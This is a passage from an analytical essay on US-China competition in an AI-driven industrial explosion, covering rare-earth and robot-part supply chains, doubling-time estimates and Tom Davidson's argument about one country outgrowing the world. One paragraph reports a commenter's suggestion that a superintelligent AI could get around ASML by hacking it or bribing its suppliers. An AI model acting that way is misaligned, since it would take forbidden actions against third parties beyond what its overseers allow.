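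China is now renewing its suspensions for short periods. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause on the October controls by two months, and both governments formalised an extension of their trade truce (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). On 24 November it did the same for the ban on gallium and related materials (Wang, 2026, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*). The separate ban on sales to American military users remains (Global Times, 2026, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*). Short extensions maintain the threat of renewed restrictions, but they also give buyers a reason to stockpile before January.

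Withholding magnets costs China very little, because it exports only about $3 billion of them a year, less than 0.1% of its total exports. Licences also let officials target particular buyers, for example by refusing a missile maker while supplying a carmaker. Applicants have to reveal a good deal about what they use the metals for.

The larger risk to China is that customers eventually leave. In 2010, during a dispute over islands in the East China Sea, China held up shipments of rare earths to Japan. Japan paid for mining and refining elsewhere and helped its manufacturers use less. Its dependence on China fell from about 90% to about 60%, but this took roughly a decade. The American government's deal with MP Materials may work faster because it guarantees a price and a buyer, though mining companies still need years to open a mine and learn to separate metals that are chemically almost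 identical.

Designers can also avoid rare earths by using ferrite magnets, but these store about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so a motor of the same strength has to be bigger and heavier. That is acceptable in a factory conveyor or a washing machine, but a serious problem in a humanoid's arm, where a heavier motor at the elbow means the shoulder needs a stronger one too.

### Robot parts

American robot makers depend on China for many parts besides magnets, but other countries also make most of those parts. In 2025 Morgan Stanley estimated that the parts for one version of Optimus would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. A humanoid that did $60,000 worth of work a year, like the half-productive one in the earlier payback estimates, would earn back the cost of its parts in about nine months with Chinese suppliers and a little over two years without them.

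Without Chinese suppliers, humanoids would therefore be much less attractive but still possible to build. The price difference would shrink if American and allied suppliers produced more. If their costs fell by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, as solar panel costs have, they would need almost five doublings to get from $131,000 to $46,000. That could take only a few years if sales tripled annually, but early buyers would have to pay the higher prices.

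The difficulty varies by part.

- **Reducers.** Japanese companies still sell excellent ones, so a robot maker that loses its Chinese supplier mainly pays more. The Japanese factories might not be able to serve everyone if demand for humanoids suddenly soared.
- **Motors.** Japan, Germany and Switzerland all have good manufacturers, but many of their motors contain Chinese magnets or magnets made from Chinese metals. Changing the supplier of the motor may not remove the dependence.
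- **Batteries.** China makes most of the world's lithium-ion cells, but humanoids need few of them. A pack of 2.3 kilowatt-hours, about the size of the one in Optimus, means that a million humanoids would use as much battery capacity as roughly 33,000 electric cars. South Korean and Japanese companies could supply that easily, provided that they could get graphite, which China also dominates.
- **Circuit boards.** China controls about half of world production. USCC's *Chained to China* (2025), from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, expects that losing Chinese boards would shut down American electronics manufacturing in several sectors, including those that supply the military.

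A Chinese cut-off would hurt ordinary American factories less than humanoid start-ups, because the factories can buy robot arms from Japanese and European firms. They could also keep using their existing robots for years if they could get spare parts, so a cut-off would mostly slow their expansion.

China would lose more by withholding robot parts than by withholding magnets. Its parts makers have thin margins and many competitors, and large foreign orders help them keep costs down. An embargo would send those orders to Japanese or South Korean rivals just as the market was starting to grow. China might do better to keep selling cheap parts, which discourages anyone else from building a factory, and save the threat of an embargo for a serious crisis.

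### How quickly each cut-off works

The times in this table are rough judgements based on the cases above. They apply to a cut-off that the supplier enforces and that users have not prepared for.

| What the supplier withholds | When users feel it | Time to find a substitute | Cost to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frontier model | Within hours | Days | Small |
| All American frontier models | Within hours | Days for a weaker model, about four months for an equal one | High |
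| AI chips, memory and chipmaking tools | One to two years | Until after 2030 | Low during a shortage, higher later |
| Rare earths and magnets | One to two months | Several years, perhaps ten | Very low at first |
| Other robot parts | Weeks to months | Months to a few years, at a much higher price | Moderate |

In a three-month dispute, China's control of magnets is probably a stronger weapon than chip controls. Chips already in Chinese data centres would keep working, while American carmakers and robot makers could run out of magnets. Over five years, chip controls do more damage because AI compute is growing quickly. A country that can't add chips falls further behind every year, while one without Chinese magnets can gradually build its own supply.

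How quickly a restriction hurts the other side also affects how it can be used. A threat to withhold magnets can influence next month's negotiations. Chip controls act too slowly for that. They work better as a steady limit on a rival's growth than as a way to win concessions, except in negotiations over removing the controls themselves.

The most effective American chokepoint is a physical supply chain, even though it protects a lead in software. Access to models is easier to cut off, but users can replace it much sooner. China can't replace the machines, materials and factory skills in the chip supply chain, which took decades to build, much like the skills behind a good reducer. The case of chips therefore supports the view that control of difficult manufacturing gives lasting power. It does not favour China's kind of manufacturing, though, since being able to make millions of drones has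 not helped China make advanced lithography machines.

Much of this supply chain is also outside the United States. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and two of the three main suppliers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean. The US government can stop some foreign sales because the products contain American technology, but it still needs its allies' cooperation. The MATCH Act, a bill American lawmakers announced in 2026, would put more pressure on ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, according to *As US chip restrictions widen, China balances export success & import dependency* (Ranping Chen, 2026). Those companies would lose Chinese customers because of an American policy, so their governments may want something in return.

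China can disrupt the same supply chain by withholding inputs. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* that more than 5% of the equipment and materials American chipmakers buy comes from China, along with about 90% of the rare earths they need. Chipmakers use small amounts of rare earths and could keep a large stock fairly cheaply, so a cutoff threatens them less than it threatens a company that makes thousands of motors a day. But if a shortage did stop a chip plant, the United States would lose some of the chips it withholds from China.

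## Could a country trail in AI models and still win through industry?

A country can run automated factories with AI models that are good enough for the work, even if they aren't the best. If China developed such models some months after the United States, it could use them in a much larger industrial base. Whether that would make up for the delay depends mainly on how fast automated industry grows.

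### An industrial lead in years

People usually describe a lead in models as a length of time and a lead in industry as a ratio, so comparing them means converting one. Suppose output in both countries doubles every *T* years, and one country starts with *k* times as much as the other. The smaller country will reach the larger one's starting point after

*T* × log₂(*k*) years,

where log₂(*k*) is the number of doublings it takes to grow *k*-fold.

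In 2025 Chinese factories installed about 354,000 industrial robots and American factories about 38,500. The ratio is 9.2, or 3.2 doublings. China's lead is therefore about 3.2 years if doubling takes one year, 6.4 years if it takes two years, and 1.6 years if it takes six months.

Robot installations are only a rough proxy for a country's capacity to grow. Installation figures measure what factories bought rather than what the country can make, and foreign companies supplied 45% of the robots China installed. The figures also give a small arm the same weight as a heavy welding robot. An automated economy would need steel, electricity and machinery too, so the table shows the formula applied to other measures, using rounded national statistics.

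| Measure | China's output relative to America's | Lead if doubling takes six months | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel production | 12 times | 1.8 years | 3.6 years | 7.2 years |
| Robots installed in 2025 | 9.2 times | 1.6 years | 3.2 years | 6.4 years |
| Factory robots at work | 5 times | 1.2 years | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |
| Electricity generation | 2.3 times | 0.6 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
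| Value added in manufacturing | 1.8 times | 0.4 years | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |

China leads by about 14 months in electricity output, Binder's preferred measure of an economy's size, assuming a one-year doubling time, and the lead is probably growing. China has added 1,100 gigawatts of capacity since 2022, nearly as much as the entire American grid, according to Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?*. But much of the 420 gigawatts it added in 2025 was solar and wind, which produce less electricity per gigawatt than coal or nuclear plants.

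Binder's remark that a two-year head start means four times the production uses the same formula in reverse and assumes that both countries start at the same size. If the United States began automated growth two years before China, it would generate 1.7 times as much electricity as China by the time China began, but it would still add fewer than half as many robots a year.

A two-year head start also looks too long, since estimates of how far Chinese models trail range from a few months to about nine. If output doubles every year, a nine-month lead multiplies it by 1.7, which is less than China's advantage on any row of the table. If output doubles every six months, the factor is 2.8, which would outweigh China's lead in electricity and value added but not in robots or steel.

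Faster industrial growth therefore favours the country with better models, at least when both countries grow at the same rate. Its lead in models is still nine months, but it needs less time to make up the same proportional shortfall in factories. Slow growth favours the country that already has the factories. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity output takes at least 2.4 years to double the first time, and at that pace a nine-month head start would add less than 25% to output.

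### What better AI adds to the same machines

The comparison so far assumes that robots are equally productive in both countries, but better AI could get more work out of the same machine. Generalist's models give a rough idea of how much. GEN-1, released about five months after GEN-0, folds boxes faster and more reliably, so the same robot could fold about 3.5 times as many. A country that doubled its number of robots every year would take about 1.8 years to increase its output by that much.

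A gain like this lasts only until the rival's models catch up, though the leader keeps the extra machines it has built in the meantime. Suppose Chinese industry doubles every year, and better AI lets American industry grow 3.5 times as fast for four months. China's advantage in robots would fall from 9.2-fold to 5.2-fold. This estimate is generous because it assumes that every factory, mine and power station would gain as much from better AI as a robot folding boxes did.

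If the United States stayed ahead in AI models and its industry therefore kept growing faster than China's, it would eventually overcome China's ninefold industrial lead, but perhaps not soon. If the number of American robots doubled every ten months and the number of Chinese robots every 12, catching up would take 16 years. If the American number doubled every six months instead, it would take 3.2 years. A small advantage in AI would therefore help little unless it made industry grow much faster.

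Better models could matter more by making robots reliable enough to work without people. Across Generalist's three tasks, the older model, GEN-0, failed 36 times as often as GEN-1. If a person has to deal with each failure, a factory using GEN-0 would need 36 times as many people to do so. Automated growth can't really begin while every few robots need a person to supervise them, because the supply of workers would soon limit it. When robots can almost work unsupervised, a modest difference between two models could decide which country starts first, though the other would still start as soon as its own models became reliable.

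### How one country could outgrow the rest

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a leading country could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions tentative and sets aside military intervention. His main argument is that growth might keep speeding up once AI can do both cognitive and physical work, because an economy could then turn its output into more labour, which would in turn produce more output.

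If growth speeds up as a country gets bigger, the bigger country pulls away. Davidson illustrates this with a simple equation:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *cY*₀*t*)

*Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time in years and *c* is a constant. If two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1 and *c* is 0.05, the larger country initially grows at 10% a year and the smaller at 5%. After five years, their outputs are 4 and 1.3, and the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 3. After nine years, they are 20 and 1.8, a ratio of 11. In year ten, the equation gives the larger country infinite output, so it can describe only part of that country's growth.

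This differs from the robot example, where growth sped up in both countries at once, to a doubling every year, and the ratio stayed at 9.2. In Davidson's equation, each country's growth speeds up only when it reaches a certain size, so the smaller country stays the same number of years behind while growth per year increases. He gives the example of a country 50% larger than its rival. At today's 3% growth, it is 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times the size of its rival's.

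Accelerating growth favours the larger economy if each country's growth depends on its own size, and the larger economy isn't necessarily the one with the best models. The United States has the larger GDP, but China makes more of the physical goods that an automated economy would need first.

### Trade and the need for half the world

Trade makes it much harder for one country to outgrow all the others. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded with each other, they would form an economy three times as large and outgrow the United States. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output before it can do without outside trade.

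He thinks a lead in AI could give a country most of the world's output. Between 1500 and 1900, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, from 1% to 8%. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's also rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce about 70% of the total. The same increase would take China from a fifth to two-thirds.

Britain is weak evidence that a country could win through industry. Its rise took 400 years, it never produced more than about a tenth of world output, and other countries copied its machines. To go from a quarter of world output to half today, the United States would have to triple its output if other countries' output stayed constant. That would take about 1.6 years if US output doubled every year, and longer if other countries were growing too.

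Davidson points out that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. His figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%. If any one of them left, the group would fall below half, which gives each ally considerable bargaining power.

No country can make everything it needs. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to recreate what companies such as ASML know. Davidson considers a case in which everyone's output falls to a third of its previous level. If output then doubled every year, recovery would take about 19 months. A government might accept that for the sake of lasting dominance, but Davidson thinks it would be more likely to reduce trade gradually.

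Another objection is that when a bloc outgrows everyone else, its members can see that the same could happen to them. If 51 of 100 equal partners leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and a single country has a government that can stop its regions from breaking away.

### Copying

Davidson takes most seriously the objection that followers can copy the leader. They don't have to repeat the leader's research, and they can take apart a robot or phone they have bought. To prevent this, the leading country's government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales abroad, which Davidson thinks would take a large, well-coordinated effort. He thinks an American-led bloc that extends today's controls on AI chips is most likely to do this, though a small group that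 had seized power might also try.

Factories make copying harder to prevent. AI supplies cognitive work, which is worth most when combined with workers, machines and raw materials. Most of those are outside the United States, so an American AI system might direct German workers using German machines to build the first capable robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. If several American AI companies competed for the work, the German manufacturers might keep most of the gains.

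This is a good argument for industry, because it suggests that automated growth will tend to begin where the factories already are. The United States could refuse to let its models direct Chinese factories, but Chinese developers would supply their own models. Refusing is more likely to work against a country with no capable AI developers, but Davidson warns that even then American companies could lose the business to Chinese ones.

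Davidson also asks whether one AI company, which is easier to coordinate than a country, could outgrow the world. Suppose it acquired $1 trillion of machinery and buildings and had nine months before a rival matched its AI. The world's total is about $400 trillion, so the company's stock would have to double every month. Davidson expects a doubling time of about one year immediately after AI can do all human work, and at that rate the company would need 8.6 years. He later decided that the nine months should start after AI has improved further, which gives the company more time to develop faster robots, but he would still bet against the company outgrowing the world.

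### Would a few months be enough?

In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a reader who had worked on AI 2027, a scenario of a very fast intelligence explosion, argued that Davidson had made copying sound too easy. People copy at human speed, so if the leader progresses 100 times as fast as people do, a competitor that spends six months reverse-engineering a new product will have copied something that is 50 years out of date at the human pace of progress. Spying would also get harder, because no human engineers would know the secrets.

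One commenter thought that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a long enough lead and nobody attacked or blockaded it. They thought a lead of years would definitely be enough, and a lead of months might be. They gave the example of Israel with a six-month lead, but conceded that the United States would catch up quickly if it had far more compute.

Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too. European companies could use Chinese models six months behind the frontier, and probably American ones as well. If AI speeds up invention 100-fold, it should also speed up copying, which is easier because the copier starts with clues.

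That reply is weaker if AI becomes far more capable in six months. Davidson accepted that in a scenario like AI 2027, six months of progress might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more intelligently. German companies using Chinese AI might then be too slow to catch up.

Davidson and the commenter still disagree about whether AI progress will level off before industry has grown very much. Davidson expects the rapid improvement in software to run out at some point. Six months later, the followers would have AI about as good as the leader's, and they would have time to catch up if automated industry still had years of growth ahead. The commenter expects the software and industrial explosions to overlap, so that by the time the followers had comparable AI, the leader would already control more than half of the world's useful industry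 and could cut everyone else off.

Davidson agreed that the leader would win if it reached half of the world's physical capital within six months of software levelling off. If the United States had to triple its share relative to everyone else's in that time, it would have to double its industry about every four months. Israel, with about 0.5% of world output, would need nearly eight doublings, or one every three and a half weeks.

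Growth that fast would require new kinds of machinery. With today's methods, even Binder's fully automated economy doubles about once a year, after a slower start. The commenter was thinking of more exotic technology, and put the chance that superintelligent AI could build nanobots within three months at between 5% and 50%. Better evidence about ordinary robots would not help much in judging that possibility.

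The disagreement also depends on how far existing companies would cooperate. Davidson argued that the leader would move faster by working with ASML and TSMC than by replacing them. ASML could demand a large share of the profits, and if the leader refused, ASML could wait six months and work with a rival. The commenter thought a superintelligent AI could get around ASML, for example by buying it, hacking it or paying its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because much of the knowledge is in people's heads or on machines with no internet connection. He also pointed out that ASML's factories contain many years' worth of its suppliers' output, which nobody could replace in a few weeks.

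A country that trails in AI models has a good chance of winning through industry if software progress levels off first and physical growth takes years. It probably doesn't have a good chance if software keeps improving rapidly while new technology makes industry double every few months.

### Do authoritarian states have an advantage?

In their January 2026 podcast, Davidson and MacAskill said that authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and discussed whether such governments could lose the race to general AI but win industrially. The advantage could be large if these governments can make their economies reinvest more. In Binder's model, reinvesting everything instead of half shortens the doubling time from 20 months to 12.

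A country that invests a larger share of its output eventually overtakes one that started earlier. Suppose a democracy reinvests half of its output and starts two years before an authoritarian rival of the same size that reinvests more. When the rival starts, the democracy's economy is 2.3 times as large. The rival catches up three years later, and five years after that its economy is four times the size of the democracy's.

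An authoritarian government could also approve new mines, power lines and factories faster. In Binder's model, permit delays greatly slow the first few years of growth. But even under heavy regulation, an automated economy could double roughly every year in the long run, according to a summary of Binder's results in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*. Regulation would therefore matter most at the start, when a few months' lead in models also matters most.

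Waste could cancel the whole advantage. If the authoritarian state put half of its output into factories that nobody needed, it would grow no faster than a democracy whose citizens consumed half. China's own planners have warned about near-identical humanoid robot companies, which shows that the risk is real. Guo and Xu argue in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (2026) that weak demand, overcapacity and persistent deflation prevent China from leading one.

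Their objection is more convincing for the next few years than for a fully automated economy. Companies with falling prices and few customers can't easily pay for better robots. But an industrial explosion would mainly produce machinery, power stations and more factories, and low household consumption would leave more output for these. Overcapacity is less of a problem when the state wants a larger industrial base for its own sake than when consumers are supposed to buy the output.

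Chips would not be the first limit on automating China's factories, although a government can't increase their supply simply by ordering it. If eight AI chips can replace more than 100 workers, as Binder assumes, Huawei's output for 2026 (equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s) could replace about 11 million workers, or a tenth of China's factory employees. That is far more than the number of robots China can install in a year. Chips could become a limit once China had tens of millions of robots, or much sooner if Binder's estimate is too optimistic.

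Democracies can also invest heavily when they think the stakes are high enough. The financial firm William Blair estimates that breaking China's rare-earth monopoly would take $360 billion to $450 billion of global investment by 2030, Semafor reported in June. That is at most about half of what Anthropic alone has promised to spend. But ITIF's *Without Fundamental Policy Change US Risks Losing Techno-Economic-Trade War With China* (2026) judges that China's size and pace probably make it too late for the United States to win, although it can still avoid losing.

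The difference between the two kinds of government might not last, because a democracy that won an industrial race could become less democratic in the process. Binder points out that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has helped keep rulers accountable. If robots did the work and the fighting, any government could become like those that live on oil revenue and can ignore their people.

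### What an industrial lead could achieve

Davidson and MacAskill also suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a technological lead of 30 years, enough for military dominance. This matches the historical record, in which output has doubled about every 30 years. But the American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, which by the same reasoning would put Britain 90 years behind. Britain is not that far behind because it trades with the United States and uses much of the same technology. The 30-year figure could be right only if the leader stopped its rivals from copying its technology.

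Even a huge economic lead doesn't by itself let a country dominate a nuclear power. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made this objection to Davidson, who agreed that he should have dealt with it. The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dictate to either, because both could respond with a nuclear attack. A country with an industrial lead could still win a conventional war or make other countries dependent on its exports. To dominate a nuclear power, it would also need a way to destroy or intercept that power's missiles, which a large enough technological lead might eventually provide.

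Davidson's second argument for how one country might outgrow the rest is partly about space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. A country that used a temporary lead to claim most of the solar system's energy could make its dominance permanent. But other countries would probably try to claim a share in proportion to their own economies. Space would turn a small lead into an overwhelming one only if the first country to arrive could keep the others out.

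The United States lags in factory robots but is strong in space launch. SpaceX could give it around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, according to Davidson and Avi Parrack in a November 2026 episode listed in Forethought's *ForeWord*. They discuss whether this could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth, and whether it could undermine nuclear deterrence. Rivals might respond by jamming or hacking satellites, firing lasers at them from the ground, or attacking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the means to break deterrence but not use them.

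Rivals could also respond to a leader's industrial growth, and slower growth would give them more time to do so. If industry doubles once a year, other governments will see the new power stations and factories long before the leader reaches half of world output. They could invest in their own industry, impose an embargo, or resort to sabotage or war. Even a fairly short interruption would be damaging. If a shortage of magnets kept American robot installations at their 2025 level for two years while China's doubled each year, China's advantage would grow from 9-fold to 37-fold. An embargo would probably not stop American installations completely, since Japanese and European robot makers would still have some magnets, but it would do the most damage when each lost year meant a lost doubling.
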